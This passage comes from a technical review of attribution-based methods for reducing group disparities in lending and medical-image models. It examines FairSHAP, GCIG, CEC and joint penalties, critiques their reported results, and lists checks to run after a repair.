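Predictive power alone is a weak defence of a flagged feature, because almost any feature in a trained model has some. The outcomes being predicted may also reflect past discrimination. Blattner and colleagues point out that if lenders charged minority borrowers higher interest rates, the extra cost would have caused some of them to default. A feature that predicts those defaults accurately could carry the effects of that discrimination into new decisions.

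Grabowicz and colleagues suggest correcting a feature that discrimination has distorted instead of deleting it. Suppose salary in the interest-rate example reflects both job-related skills s and racial discrimination by employers, so that x₁ = s + z. The clerks' rule is then base rate − s − 2z, and the gap is 4. If the lender averages race out of only the interest-rate model, the rule becomes base rate − s − z and the gap is 2, because salary still reflects the employers' discrimination. If the lender first averages race out of a model of salary and then out of the interest-rate model, the rule becomes base rate − s, and the gap is zero if skills do not differ between the groups. To do this, the lender needs data on applicants' skills or a corrected salary from another source, such as the employer.

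## Using local attributions to change the data or the training

Deleting or correcting a feature changes everyone's records in the same way. Local attributions allow a narrower repair because they can identify particular values in particular people's records. A developer can edit those values and retrain the model, or keep the data and add a training penalty that grows when attributions differ between groups.

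### Editing individual values with FairSHAP

Bian (2025), in *FairSHAP*, edits training records one value at a time. The method relies on a measure called discriminative risk, the change in a model's output when a person's group changes and everything else stays the same:

DR(x) = |F(x, group A) − F(x, group B)|

FairSHAP has five steps:

1. Train a model on the original data.
2. Match each person in one group with the most similar person in the other group who has the same true outcome.
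3. Use Shapley values to divide the difference in discriminative risk between the person and the match among the features. Here v(S) is the risk of a record that takes the features in S from the person and the rest from the match, minus the match's own risk.
4. If a feature's Shapley value is at least 0.05, replace the person's value with the match's value.
5. Repeat with the groups' roles reversed, combine the edited records and train a new model on them.

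Suppose the lender adds a bonus of 0.2 for members of group A with at least 5 years of employment. An applicant in group A has an income of 60 and 5 years of employment, and the match in group B has the same income and 3 years of employment. Switching the applicant's group changes the score by 0.2, while switching the match's group has no effect on the score. FairSHAP attributes the whole 0.2 to employment, so it changes the applicant's 5 years to 3. The applicant really has 5 years of employment, so this change does not correct an error.

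If the lender instead gives the bonus to everyone in group A, discriminative risk is 0.2 for every applicant. A person and their match have the same risk, so there is no difference to divide among the features, and FairSHAP edits nothing. It also edits nothing under the income-only rule, where the risk is zero but the score gap is 0.4. FairSHAP can edit data only where the effect of group membership varies with other features.

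### The guarantee and the interaction residual

Bian proves a guarantee for each edited record:

DR after = DR before − sum of the replaced features' Shapley values + I(x)

The last term, the interaction residual, is defined as whatever makes the equation hold, so the guarantee is useful only if the residual is small. In the next example, the applicant has a high income and long employment, and the match has neither.

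| High values in the record | Discriminative risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Income only | 0.08 |
| Years employed only | 0.10 |
| Both | 0.10 |

The Shapley values are 0.04 for income and 0.06 for employment, so FairSHAP replaces only employment. The record then has a high income only, and its risk falls from 0.10 to 0.08. The reduction is 0.02 instead of the expected 0.06, so the residual is 0.04.

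Bian shows that the residual is at most a constant times the square of the distance between the person and the match. The Shapley values shrink only in proportion to that distance, so the residual becomes negligible by comparison when matches are close enough. The proof assumes a smooth model, but the main experiments used XGBoost, whose output changes in jumps. The matches were also only relatively close. On Adult, the average distance was 1.56 for matches and 3.98 for random pairs. The guarantee covers only how the original model responds to the edited record, not the new model that the developer trains in step 5.

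A second theorem shows that, for outputs between 0 and 1, the gap between the groups' average scores is at most the discriminative risk plus the distance between the groups' distributions of the other features. That distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. In the loan example, they do not overlap, so the bound would allow any gap.

### What the edits achieved

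Bian tested FairSHAP on five datasets and left the test records unedited. The table omits one dataset, where the original gap was only 0.001.

| Dataset and attribute | DR: original | DR: FairSHAP | Gap: original | Gap: attribute removed | Gap: FairSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.032 | 0.027 | 0.181 | 0.177 | 0.156 |
| Adult, race | 0.040 | 0.028 | 0.103 | 0.097 | 0.085 |
| COMPAS, sex | 0.088 | 0.063 | 0.155 | 0.108 | 0.133 |
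| COMPAS, race | 0.100 | 0.084 | 0.144 | 0.207 | 0.134 |
| German credit, sex | 0.079 | 0.024 | 0.051 | 0.052 | 0.030 |
| Credit card default, sex | 0.023 | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.026 | 0.031 |

The demographic parity difference fell in every row, accuracy dropped by less than one percentage point, and FairSHAP edited at most 1.6% of the training values. But removing sex from the data narrowed the gap more on COMPAS and on the card data. Some of the improvements are small compared with the variation between test samples. On German credit, the gap fell by 0.021, while its standard deviation across the five samples was 0.035. Other gaps did not always narrow, and the gap in true positive rates between racial groups on COMPAS rose from 0.144 to 0.157.

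One of the comparison methods removes each feature's linear correlation with the protected attribute. On Adult, it reduced discriminative risk by sex to zero but left a demographic parity difference of 0.182. Begley and colleagues similarly found that a disparity remained when their network stopped responding to recorded sex.

To check whether the Shapley values contributed anything, Bian also matched people in the same way but replaced about as many values as FairSHAP had, chosen at random. On Adult, this lowered discriminative risk almost as much, to 0.028, but left the gap at 0.182. On COMPAS by sex, the gap was 0.154 with random replacements and 0.133 with FairSHAP. Choosing values by attribution therefore helped reduce the gap, but on Adult it hardly affected discriminative risk, the quantity that the Shapley values divide among the features.

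According to Popoola and Sheppard's survey, Wang and Wu (2024) edit the training data to bring the two groups' distributions of attributions closer together. Training penalties serve a similar purpose but leave the data unchanged.

### One person, two group baselines

*Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* presents Group Counterfactual Integrated Gradients (GCIG). For each person, GCIG calculates IG twice, from two baselines. One is the average of the people in group A with the same true outcome as the person, and the other is the corresponding average for group B. It rescales each set of attributions to a length of 1, so that only the proportions and signs matter, and measures how far apart the two sets are. Training then minimises

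total loss = prediction loss + λ₁ × attribution disparity + λ₂ × equalised odds penalty

The baselines are running averages that the training algorithm treats as fixed. Otherwise, the model could lower the penalty by moving the baselines instead of changing how it uses the features.

The paper compares this with ordinary training and five established methods: repairing the input data, setting separate decision thresholds for each group, two kinds of constrained training, and adversarial debiasing. The table shows the results for ordinary training and the full GCIG objective. The equalised odds gap here is the sum of the gaps in true and false positive rates, and F1 measures accuracy from 0 to 1.

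| Dataset | Disparity: ordinary | Disparity: GCIG | Odds gap: ordinary | Odds gap: GCIG | F1: ordinary | F1: GCIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.190 | 0.066 | 0.333 | 0.120 | 0.830 | 0.833 |
| COMPAS | 0.193 | 0.034 | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.967 | 0.967 |
| Adult | 0.191 | 0.054 | 0.142 | 0.141 | 0.669 | 0.676 |
| Bank marketing | 0.169 | 0.057 | 0.076 | 0.062 | 0.538 | 0.534 |

GCIG reduced attribution disparity by about two-thirds or more on every dataset, far more than any other method, but it was the only method designed to reduce it. The outcome gap fell substantially only on German credit, and that improvement may come from the equalised odds penalty, which is also part of GCIG's objective.

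The paper tests the two penalties separately only on COMPAS, where the outcome gap was 0.017 with either penalty, both or neither. In that experiment, the model without penalties already had an attribution disparity of 0.030, lower than the 0.034 that GCIG reached in the main comparison, so the size of GCIG's effect on COMPAS is unclear. The F1 of 0.967 is also suspiciously high. Bian's models predicted reoffending on COMPAS with an accuracy of about 67%, so one of the inputs in the GCIG experiments may reveal the outcome.

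### Two people, one baseline

Popoola and Sheppard (2025) also developed a different penalty, Counterfactual Explanation Consistency (CEC), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*. Their concern is that a lender may reach the same decision for two similar applicants for different reasons. In their example, a lender judges men mainly on credit score and women mainly on employment history, which equal approval rates would not reveal.

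CEC works as follows:

1. Choose the financial features that may legitimately affect the decision, such as income and the ratio of debt to income.
2. Match each person with the member of the other group who is closest on those features and has the same true outcome.
3. Calculate IG for both people from one shared baseline, the average of the first person's group among people with that outcome.
4. Rescale both sets of attributions to a length of 1, measure the distance between them and divide it by 2. The score is 0 for identical attributions and 1 for opposite ones.

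The training objective adds the average squared score and an equalised odds penalty to the prediction loss. Popoola and Sheppard compared CEC with ordinary training and the same five methods on German credit, Adult, simulated data and 2024 mortgage records collected under the US Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. In this table, the equalised odds gap is the larger of the two gaps in error rates.

| Dataset | CEC score: ordinary | CEC score: penalised | Odds gap: ordinary | Odds gap: penalised | F1: ordinary | F1: penalised |
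|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.559 | 0.208 | 0.210 | 0.018 | 0.826 | 0.815 |
| Adult | 0.478 | 0.083 | 0.124 | 0.062 | 0.678 | 0.656 |
| Simulated | 0.293 | 0.275 | 0.049 | 0.019 | 0.937 | 0.951 |
| Mortgages | 0.360 | 0.159 | 0.006 | 0.008 | 0.989 | 0.968 |

The penalised score for the mortgage data is 0.26 in the paper's text but 0.159 in its table. An F1 of 0.989 is again hard to believe for lending decisions, especially since the public mortgage records lack credit scores.

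Unlike GCIG, CEC appears to narrow outcome gaps by itself. When Popoola and Sheppard trained on German credit with the CEC penalty but without the equalised odds penalty, the gap fell from 0.26 to exactly zero. They suggest that outcome fairness may follow naturally from consistent reasoning. But the F1 of that model, 0.8235, points to a simpler explanation. In German credit, 70% of the applicants are good risks, so a model that approves everyone has a precision of 0.7, a recall of 1 and an F1 of

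2 × 0.7 × 1 / (0.7 + 1) = 0.8235

A model that approves everyone also has zero gaps between groups. Popoola and Sheppard report that strong CEC penalties pushed the model towards near-constant predictions. The 0.018 in the table may have a similar cause, since that model's approval rates for the two groups were within 0.009 of each other and its F1 was also close to 0.82.

### The dispute over group baselines

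GCIG depends on using a different baseline for each group. Popoola and Sheppard argue for CEC on the grounds that such baselines can create a difference where the model makes none. In their example, one applicant earns $60,000 and belongs to a group with an average income of $50,000, and another earns $62,000 and belongs to a group with an average of $55,000. The model gives income the same weight for both.

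| Baseline | First applicant | Second applicant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each applicant's own group | 60 − 50 = 10 | 62 − 55 = 7 | 3 |
| First applicant's group for both | 60 − 50 = 10 | 62 − 50 = 12 | −2 |

With separate baselines, income seems to count for more in the first applicant's score, although the second applicant earns more. With a shared baseline, the difference of −2 matches the difference in their incomes. Popoola and Sheppard prove that when a model's gradients are roughly constant, separate baselines add a term to the difference in attributions, equal to the gradient times the difference between the baselines. Here, that term is 5, which changes the difference from −2 to 3.

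Popoola and Sheppard's objection, as stated, is about comparing two people, whereas GCIG compares two explanations of the same person. It gives the first applicant an attribution of 10 from a baseline of 50 and 5 from a baseline of 55. Only the baseline has changed, so the comparison doesn't mix two effects, but the whole difference is now the extra term they object to. In a linear model, the raw difference between the two attributions is the feature's weight times the difference between the group averages, whoever the person is.

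Rescaling the attributions does not solve this. Suppose an applicant has an income of 70 and 5 years of employment, and the lender uses its original rule, which ignores group membership. Group A again averages an income of 60 and 5 years of employment, and group B averages 50 and 3.

| | Income | Years employed | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| From group A's average | 0.2 | 0 | 1, 0 |
| From group B's average | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.89, 0.45 |

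The rescaled attributions are 0.46 apart, although the lender applies one rule to everyone. Under the income-only rule, the distance for this applicant is zero, but the gap between the groups is still 0.4. For an applicant whose income of 55 falls between the two averages, the same rule gives attributions with opposite signs and a distance of 2, the largest possible. The objection therefore applies to GCIG in substance. A high GCIG score means that an explanation depends on the reference group, which can happen without any difference in how the model treats people.

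The shared baseline removes that problem from CEC, but Popoola and Sheppard acknowledge that imperfect matches can still raise the score of a model that treats groups identically. Suppose an applicant in group B has an income of 60 and 5 years of employment, and the closest match in group A has an income of 60 and 3 years. The original rule, with group B's average as the baseline, gives the applicant 0.2 for each feature and the match 0.2 for income only. The CEC score is 0.38, about the same as the scores of ordinary models on the mortgage data. Popoola and Sheppard's simulated data suggest that the effect is large, because ordinary training scored 0.293 even though the outcomes depend only on financial features that are unrelated to group membership. A high score is therefore weak evidence of the differential treatment that lending law prohibits.

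### Joint penalties and the cancellation ratio

A third penalty compares group averages measured from a common reference point, so it does not depend on matching or on group baselines. *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity* applies this penalty to medical images. A network converts each image into a list of D numbers. A final linear layer multiplies each number by a weight to get that number's contribution, then adds the contributions to get the score.

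For people with the same true outcome, let Δₖ be a group's average contribution from number k minus the average for everyone. The group's average score then differs from the overall average by the sum of the Δₖ. This sum can be small even if the individual Δₖ are large, because positive and negative ones offset each other. The cancellation ratio measures how much of the difference disappears in this way:

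C = 1 − |Σ Δₖ| / Σ |Δₖ|

The loan example, with income and employment in place of the network's numbers, gives the two extremes for group A.

| Case | Income | Years employed | Score difference | Sum of absolute differences | Cancellation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Opposing features | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |

A low ratio is not a sign of fairness by itself, since it is zero in the original example, where the gap is largest. The paper accordingly uses the ratio for diagnosis and trains the network on the two differences themselves:

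total loss = prediction loss + λ₁ × output disparity + λ₂ × attribution disparity / D

Attribution disparity is the sum of the |Δₖ|, averaged over groups and outcomes. Output disparity can be any of three existing penalties for unequal outcomes. The researchers trained 960 models to recognise malignant skin lesions in women and men, and glaucoma in Asian, Black and white patients. The table shows equalised odds differences, in percentage points, for the fairest models that lost little or no accuracy.

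| Output penalty | Skin: output only | Skin: joint | Glaucoma: output only | Glaucoma: joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanEodd | 5.52 | 4.20 | 8.30 | 6.09 |
| Fairret | 5.90 | 3.79 | 8.34 | 7.17 |
| DiffEodd | 5.99 | 3.67 | 7.20 | 6.55 |

The joint penalty did better in all six comparisons, and balanced accuracy changed by at most 0.4 points. Cancellation ratios fell from 0.63–0.83 to 0.29–0.46. The table is better evidence than the GCIG and CEC scores because it measures errors in decisions instead of attributions.

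The comparison still gives the joint penalty an advantage. The researchers tried 25 combinations of penalty strengths for each joint method but only five strengths for each output penalty. They then used results on the test data to choose the models in the table, and the best of 25 will often beat the best of five by luck. A broader comparison, which scored each method across its range of trade-offs between accuracy and fairness, found gains of 1.5% to 10.6%, but having more settings to choose from helps the joint methods there too.

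The fall in cancellation is also limited evidence, because the ratio can drop to zero without any prediction changing. This would happen if a network computed the entire score internally and stored it in a single number. The contributions are also those of the network's internal numbers, so a doctor cannot use them to see which part of an image produces the gap.

### Whether equal attributions narrow the gap

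The answer depends on which attributions are equal. In the medical study, the contributions add up to the score, so if each contribution has the same average in every group, the score does too. The attribution penalty sets an upper limit on the gap in scores between groups among people with the same outcome. GCIG and CEC set no such limit because both discard the size of the attributions. CEC also compares only similar people, but the gap between groups depends partly on how dissimilar their members are.

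The measurements fit this reasoning. Across 140 models in the GCIG experiments, the equalised odds gap accounted for only 5.9% of the variation in attribution disparity. On Adult and COMPAS, the correlation between the two was close to zero and slightly negative.

*Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning* provides the most direct test. Its penalty is the average difference between the gradients for matched people from the two groups. The table shows results for four of its seven datasets and the average across all seven.

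| Dataset | Parity gap: ordinary | Parity gap: penalised | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law school | 0.201 | 0.063 | 89.9% | 89.5% |
| Adult | 0.180 | 0.154 | 85.1% | 84.0% |
| COMPAS | 0.239 | 0.261 | 68.1% | 68.3% |
| Simulated | 0.336 | 0.222 | 88.6% | 87.2% |
| Average of seven | 0.191 | 0.122 | 84.4% | 83.5% |

The penalty reduced the SHAP attribution of the protected attribute to almost zero on every dataset. The gap usually narrowed but did not close, and on COMPAS it widened. When the researchers first removed information about the protected attribute from the data, penalised models had gaps of at most 0.053. They conclude that the remaining gaps come from the data, while the penalty removes the disparity that the model adds. Models they trained to equalise outcomes directly favoured the disadvantaged group to offset the differences in the data,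 so their attributions became unequal.

When groups differ on features that the model uses, a penalty for treating similar people differently can conflict with a penalty for unequal approval rates.

### Checks after the repair

The first check is to measure the gaps and the accuracy again on data not used for training, editing or choosing the penalty's strength. The developer should use the lender's actual cutoff and check every gap that matters. Comparing the new model with one that approves everyone takes one extra calculation and would have revealed the problem with the zero gap on German credit. The new dataset should also be large enough to detect the improvement. German credit has 1,000 records, so each of Bian's five test samples contained only 200 people.

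The second check is to calculate attributions with a method that training did not use, because a model can learn to score well under one method without changing much else. The reported scores for GCIG and CEC come from the same attributions that training aligned. The study of matched gradients avoided this problem by training on gradients and scoring the models with SHAP.

Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL*, show how far the results can diverge. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits in images where the shade of a grey square in one corner indicated the digit. They then penalised attributions that fell on the square. The table shows how much of the square each method still highlighted, and the networks' accuracy on test images where the shade was random.

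| | No penalty | Penalty on plain gradients | Penalty on GradCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 23.1% | 0% | 11.9% |
| Integrated gradients | 41.3% | 0% | 21.0% |
| GradCAM | 38.7% | 13.3% | 1.5% |
| LIME | 59.8% | 32.1% | 33.3% |
| Accuracy | 78.9% | 98.8% | 97.4% |

Each penalty worked best on the method it targeted. IG can't independently check a gradient penalty because it is built from the same gradients. LIME still highlighted a third of the square in both penalised models. But the model with the gradient penalty was as accurate as one trained without the squares, so it had evidently stopped relying on them, and LIME's result was probably misleading. When two attribution methods give different results, the developer has to change the input and observe the output to find out which is right. Wang and colleagues similarly found that explanations can help to train fairer hate-speech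 models but are unreliable for choosing between them.

Next, the developer should check whether proxies have taken over the repaired feature's share of the gap, by comparing each feature's share before and after the repair with the same baseline and output. If a repair replaced the lender's original rule with the one that uses only employment, income's share would fall from 0.2 to 0, but employment's would rise from 0.2 to 0.4.

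The last check is to compare the method with a repair that does not use attributions, at similar accuracy. For edited data, the natural comparisons are removing the protected attribute and replacing random values between matched people. For a training penalty, the natural comparison is a penalty on the gap itself. On Adult, one such method reduced the equalised odds gap to 0.061, while GCIG left it at 0.141, but GCIG had the higher F1, 0.676 against 0.627. To find out which is better, a developer would have to vary the strength of both penalties and compare the gaps at the same F1. GCIG also slows training by a factor roughly equal to the number of points on the integration path, typically 8 to 16, which is hard to justify if a direct penalty narrows the gap just as much.
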